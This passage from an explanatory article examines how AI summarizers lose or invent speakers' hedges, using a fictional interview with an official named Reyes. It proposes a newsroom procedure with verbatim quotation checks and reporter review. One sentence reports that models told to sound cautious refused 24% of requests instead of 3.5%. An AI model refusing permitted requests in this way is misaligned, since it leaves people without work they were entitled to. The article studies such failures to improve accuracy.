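3. An answer earns more reward if its stated scores are close to those estimates. It can also earn reward for being correct, for having confidence that matches its accuracy, and for following the format.
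4. The model predicts what share of its scores are close to the estimates. If it predicts P and the true share is T, its self-judgment scores Z = 1 − (P − T)².
5. If an answer's scores match the estimates better than average, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 90% when the true share is 50% gets a multiplier of 1.84, and a perfect prediction gets 2.
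6. After training, another language model turns the scores into suitable hedges and edits the text to read naturally.

Liu and colleagues report that the metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average.

A model could do very well by this measure and still lose Reyes's "probably". Suppose it summarizes her interview ten times and writes "The line will open by June" every time. Because the answers agree, its estimated confidence is high. The method rewards a high score, and the rewriting step would not add a hedge. The method could also add doubt that Reyes didn't express. If the recording is unclear and the model's summaries vary between 14 and 40 million, the rewriting step may add "perhaps", and readers will think that Reyes does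 not know her own budget. The reward for correctness would help only if it counted a missing "probably" as an error.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* also suggests the two kinds of uncertainty are separate. The researchers asked models whether they supported or opposed scientific claims, then compared the answers with how the models had changed the claims' certainty when rewriting them. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the changes. Improving a model's sense of its own confidence may therefore do little to help it preserve a speaker's hedges.

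A model's own hedges are also hard to interpret. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how confident 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, that average differed from a model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. If a summary mixes the model's "probably" with Reyes's, readers cannot tell whose doubt it is or how much doubt it expresses. Training examples should therefore use hedges in the summary sentence only for the speaker's doubts and put the model's doubts in a separate note, as in the table.

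### Summaries that hedge too much

Training against lost hedges could go too far. An overcorrected summary of the Reyes interview might read:

> Reyes said the line will probably open by June and apparently joked that the mayor would drive the first tram. She first said the line was 40 million over budget, then suggested it may be 14 million. She also mentioned that her predecessor called it a vanity project, a view she may not share.

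This summary makes a figure that Reyes stated firmly sound uncertain and draws attention to a slip she corrected at once. It also includes a joke that a short summary could omit. False doubt can also change what readers do. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an AI system's plain answers to trivia questions nearly 90% of the time, but when its answer included a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

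Models rarely add doubt at present, as Du and colleagues found in medical notes, but removing one bias can create its opposite. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, now penalized correct answers for being long. Similarly, when Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious and uncertain, the models refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%.

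Developers should count added and lost hedges separately, because an average can hide overcorrection. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, telling models to preserve certainty made them about as likely to weaken claims as to strengthen them, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. A developer who tracked only the average would see almost no bias.

They should also count omissions, since Ye and colleagues' summaries were more abstract and left out details that might have been wrong. An interview summarizer trained the same way might stop mentioning the opening date, which would avoid attributing a false promise to Reyes but would also omit her forecast.

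## Building and checking a summarizer that quotes people

Most newsrooms can't retrain a model, but they can decide what it reads, what it may put in quotation marks and who checks the result. The procedure proposed below combines methods from several fields, and nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

### The procedure

1. **Keep the audio.** Save the recording and a full transcript with the fillers, laughter and corrections left in. Number every word and store its time in the recording, so that anyone can replay a passage. If readers need a clean transcript, make a separate copy.
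2. **Label the statements.** A model reads the whole transcript, including the questions, and lists the statements that matter for the summary. For each one it records who spoke, whose view it is and how far the speaker stands behind it. It also marks the words that show this, such as "probably", and it may answer "can't tell".
3. **Link corrections to earlier claims.** The model goes through the transcript again, looking only for remarks that withdraw or change something. Software links each one to the earlier claim, which stays on the list with the label "withdrawn".
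4. **Choose quotations by position.** The model gives the numbers of the first and last words it wants to quote, and software copies those words from the transcript. If the selection omits a hedge, the paraphrase has to supply it.
5. **Write the paraphrase.** A model writes the summary from the claims that still stand and leaves a placeholder for each quotation. Software fills in the placeholders and rejects any quotation marks the model typed itself.
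6. **Check both.** Software runs a verbatim check on the quotations, an LLM judge compares the paraphrase with the transcript, and the reporter replays the passages behind each sentence.
7. **Revise.** Change only the faulty sentence, then repeat the checks. Repeat them after any later edit too, since an editing tool can alter a quotation that was once accurate.

For the Reyes interview, steps 2 and 3 should produce a list like this:

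| Reyes's words | Whose view | Commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line will probably open by June." | Reyes's | Likely, not certain | Stands |
| "And the mayor will drive the first tram himself." [laughs] | Can't tell | Possibly a joke | Reporter to replay |
| "We are 40 million over budget." | Reyes's | Full when she said it | Withdrawn |
| "Sorry, scratch that, 14 million." | Reyes's | Full | Stands, replaces 40 million |
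| "My predecessor called it a vanity project." | Her predecessor's | She vouches only that he said it | Stands |

The reporter plays the second line, hears a joke and leaves it out. In the first line, the model selects words 3 to 7, which include "probably". The finished summary reads:

> Reyes said the tram line "will probably open by June" and is 14 million over budget. She said her predecessor had called it a vanity project.

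The budget figure has no quotation marks because Reyes never said it in a complete sentence. "Vanity project" has none either, because she may have been paraphrasing her predecessor, and readers can't confirm his exact words from her interview.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on other material. Models often made mistakes when labelling medical findings in a study by Du and colleagues and when sorting utterances in *Grounded Continuation*. A wrong label in step 2 affects every later step. If the model wrongly lists "vanity project" as Reyes's own view, the later steps will quote the words correctly but attribute the view to the wrong person. The reporter should therefore check the labels as well as the finished text.

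*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites LongCite, an earlier system that trained models to point to supporting sentences by number, as an example of choosing text by position. Pointing to single words is riskier, because a model that miscounts by one could cut off a "not". Instead, the model could type out the quote, and the tool could look it up in the transcript and reject it if it isn't there.

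### What a verbatim check accepts

An exact-match check would reject an accurate quotation over a curly apostrophe or a line break, so developers set it to ignore some differences. Each allowance can also let a misquotation through.

| What the check overlooks | Difference it is meant to forgive | Misquotation it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | A missing comma | "14 million" for "1.4 million" |
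| All spaces | A line break | "apart" for "a part" |
| Where words begin and end | None, but it is the simplest way to search | "likely to open" for "unlikely to open" |
| Words replaced by an ellipsis | A long aside | "The line will ... open by June" |

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of match. An *exact* match has the same characters in the same order as the source. A *normalized* match may differ from the source in capitalization, quotation mark and dash style, and spacing between words. An *elided* match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side must appear in the source in the same order. The check ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two others must remain.

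The last rule would pass "The line will ... open by June", because its two pieces have 13 and 12 characters. It would also pass "The line will ... not ... open by June", although Reyes never said "not", because the check ignores pieces that short. Zhang and colleagues wrote these rules for quotations from medical guidelines, where few writers would try such a cut. An interview tool should send every quotation with an ellipsis to an editor.

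Transcription software or a typist adds the punctuation to an interview transcript, so a quotation with a different comma is not a misquotation. The check can ignore punctuation between words but should keep decimal points and apostrophes, or "we're" will match "were". It should also search only the named speaker's words, at the position stored in step 4. Otherwise it could find "a badly planned start" in the interviewer's question and approve it as a quotation from Reyes.

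Even a perfect check compares the quotation with the transcript, not with the recording, so a misheard figure will pass.

### How often models copy exactly

Chen and Ou (2026) ran such a check in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*. They had models turn parent-teacher interviews into goals for children's special education plans and list the parent's concerns, each with a quotation meant to be in the parent's own words. The check removed all spaces, which is harmless in Chinese because the script doesn't separate words with them, but it counted differences in punctuation as errors.

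| Model | Quotations | Found word for word |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze-7B before training | 28 | 25.0% |
| Breeze-7B after training | 21 | 81.0% |

The quotations come from only ten interviews, and GPT-5.4 wrote all ten, so no real parent or teacher took part. With 32 quotations, a rate near 47% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the leaders is too wide for that.

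The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not tell the model to copy them exactly, which may be why GPT-5.4 and Gemini tidied or paraphrased some quotations. Some of their other quotations failed only because of punctuation. When Chen and Ou ignored punctuation, both models' match rates rose to 59.4%, but 13 of each model's 32 quotations still had different wording.

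Clearer instructions probably help a lot. Zhang and colleagues explicitly told models to copy verbatim, and 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed their check. Their sources were written guidelines in English, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference, but including it has no downside for a newsroom.

Training also helped Breeze-7B, a small model that Chen and Ou trained on 582 examples. The examples that the teachers had reviewed all copied quotations exactly. The model takes about four minutes per interview on one consumer graphics card, so a reporter with a confidential source could use a similar model without sending the transcript to an outside company.

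### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

A summarizer can copy a quotation exactly and still attach it to a claim that goes further than what the speaker said. Suppose a summary says that the line "will probably open by June" because the trams passed their tests. Reyes said both things, but the paraphrase adds that one was the reason for the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of gap occurs in medical answers. They gave 14 models 222 model-written questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, along with the relevant sections. Each model answered in two or three sentences and attached a short quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations, and an LLM judge then decided whether they supported every point of the claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, as a busy reader might.

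Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully substantiated only 37.1% of the claims. When the researchers repeated the test twice, the share of fully substantiated claims was about 43% each time. The best model in the main test, GPT-5 mini, fully substantiated 78.3% of its claims. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels matched those verdicts in 91% and 89% of cases.

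When a claim lacked support, it was usually because Opus 5 had quoted too little of the right passage, not because the claim was false. In one case, it recommended low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman from the twelfth week, but the quotation covered only the aspirin, not the week. The judge found the missing evidence for most such claims when it searched the sections Opus 5 had read, and this raised the share of claims with full support to 85.1%.

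Opus 5 made 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support. Of these, 347 added a detail that was not in the quotation, such as the twelfth week. Another 40 were stronger than the quotation, as when "should" becomes "must". These errors resemble dropping a speaker's "probably", but the count is uncertain because two other judges found only 22 and 20 of them.

Changing the prompt and shortening the claims could narrow the gap. When the prompt asked for a quotation that supports every point, rather than a short quotation, Opus 5's share rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and the quotations got longer. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Opus 5 fully supported 59% of those under 25 words, compared with 28% of those with 35 or more. A summarizer should therefore put one claim in each sentence, which also makes the reporter's check easier.

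Even when a quotation fully supports a claim in the summary, the speaker may have withdrawn those words later in the interview. The judge in step 6 therefore needs the surrounding transcript and the list of withdrawn claims.

### Finding errors and then revising

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, tested an early version of steps 6 and 7 on meeting summaries. They collected 200 summaries by older models, 169 of which contained errors. GPT-4 Turbo looked for nine types of error, and a second copy used the findings to rewrite the summary.

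The search worked best when a separate copy of the model looked for each of the nine types of error and explained its reasoning. The researchers report an average accuracy of about 89%, although their figures for the individual types average closer to 87%. A single copy looking for all nine types did at least 13 percentage points worse.

Accuracy was lowest for the type of error that matters most here, statements that conflict with the meeting or don't appear in it. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a summary contained such an error 72% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right for 62% of the summaries. For a category that includes misattributed statements, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 81% for always answering "no".

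Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rank the original, revised and human-written summaries, and its rankings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. The original summaries had an average rank of 6.75, where lower is better. Summaries revised with the explanations averaged 3.75, slightly better than the human-written ones at 4.04. Summaries from a model that had the transcript but no list of errors averaged 4.82.

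A model wrote those revised summaries from the draft and the explanations, without the transcript. Adding the transcript made the average rank worse, partly because the model then repeated itself. Leaving the transcript out would be risky for an interview summary, because if the explanation wrongly described Reyes as serious about the mayor, the second model couldn't check that against the interview. The rankings reflect repetition, structure and omissions as well as accuracy, so a better rank doesn't prove that the revision preserved anyone's views.

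GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and current models may find more errors. Later work has refined both the search for errors and the revision. Asgari and colleagues use checklists for the search, and *Detect, Remask, Repair* uses targeted edits for the revision. Step 7 changes only the faulty sentence because targeted edits worked better than full rewrites on dialogues.

### Review by the reporter

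Reading a wrong summary can change what a person remembers, so even a reporter who was in the room may not notice the errors. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later had them read a summary of it. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the 331 participants saw either a stop sign or a yield sign at the junction, read the summary one to two days later, and then answered questions about the video.

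Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a summary with the wrong sign. Guessing between the two signs would be right about half the time. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary did not protect them from this error, and neither did their distrust of AI.

The videos were 25-second animations, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) notes, and the researchers planted the wrong sign in the misleading summaries. A reporter who asked about the opening date may remember the answer better than a viewer remembers a road sign, but an hour-long interview contains far more details than a short clip, and "probably" is an easy one to forget. The study can't show how often a summary would mislead a reporter, but it gives a good reason not to rely on whether a sentence "sounds right".

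Timing may add to the problem. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which misleading information harmed recall more when people received it just before a memory test than just after the event. A reporter who reads the summary just before trying to recall the interview is in much the same position as the people misled just before the test.

Warning reporters to be sceptical may not help much either. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they trusted the reviews more, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people realized.

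The reporter should therefore replay each passage and decide what the speaker meant before reading the summary sentence based on it and comparing the two. The reporter should also do this before looking at the model's labels, because Min and colleagues rechecked annotators' work and found that they had often copied a model's wrong suggestion. This would take a minute or two for the short Reyes summary. The reporter should also look through the statements the summary left out, because replaying only the passages it used can't reveal an omission.

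### Review by the speaker

Reyes knows better than anyone whether she was joking about the mayor. She can also correct a misheard name or a wrong speaker label, and if the recording is unclear, she can say which figure she meant. But a misleading summary can distort her memory as easily as the reporter's. She also has an interest in how she comes across, so she might object to an accurate sentence about the overrun and let a flattering mistake pass.

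A reporter can limit both problems by asking the interviewee narrow questions before showing her any summary. "Were you serious about the mayor driving the first tram?" is better than "Is this summary all right?", which invites her to rewrite the interview. Playing her the recorded passage is even better, because she can hear what she said instead of relying on memory.

The reporter should rely on the recording for what Reyes said, and can use her answer to help work out what she meant. Any new figure she gives goes on the list as a later correction, with its date. If she says she was serious about the mayor, the reporter has news that the summary left out, and can call the mayor's office to confirm it.
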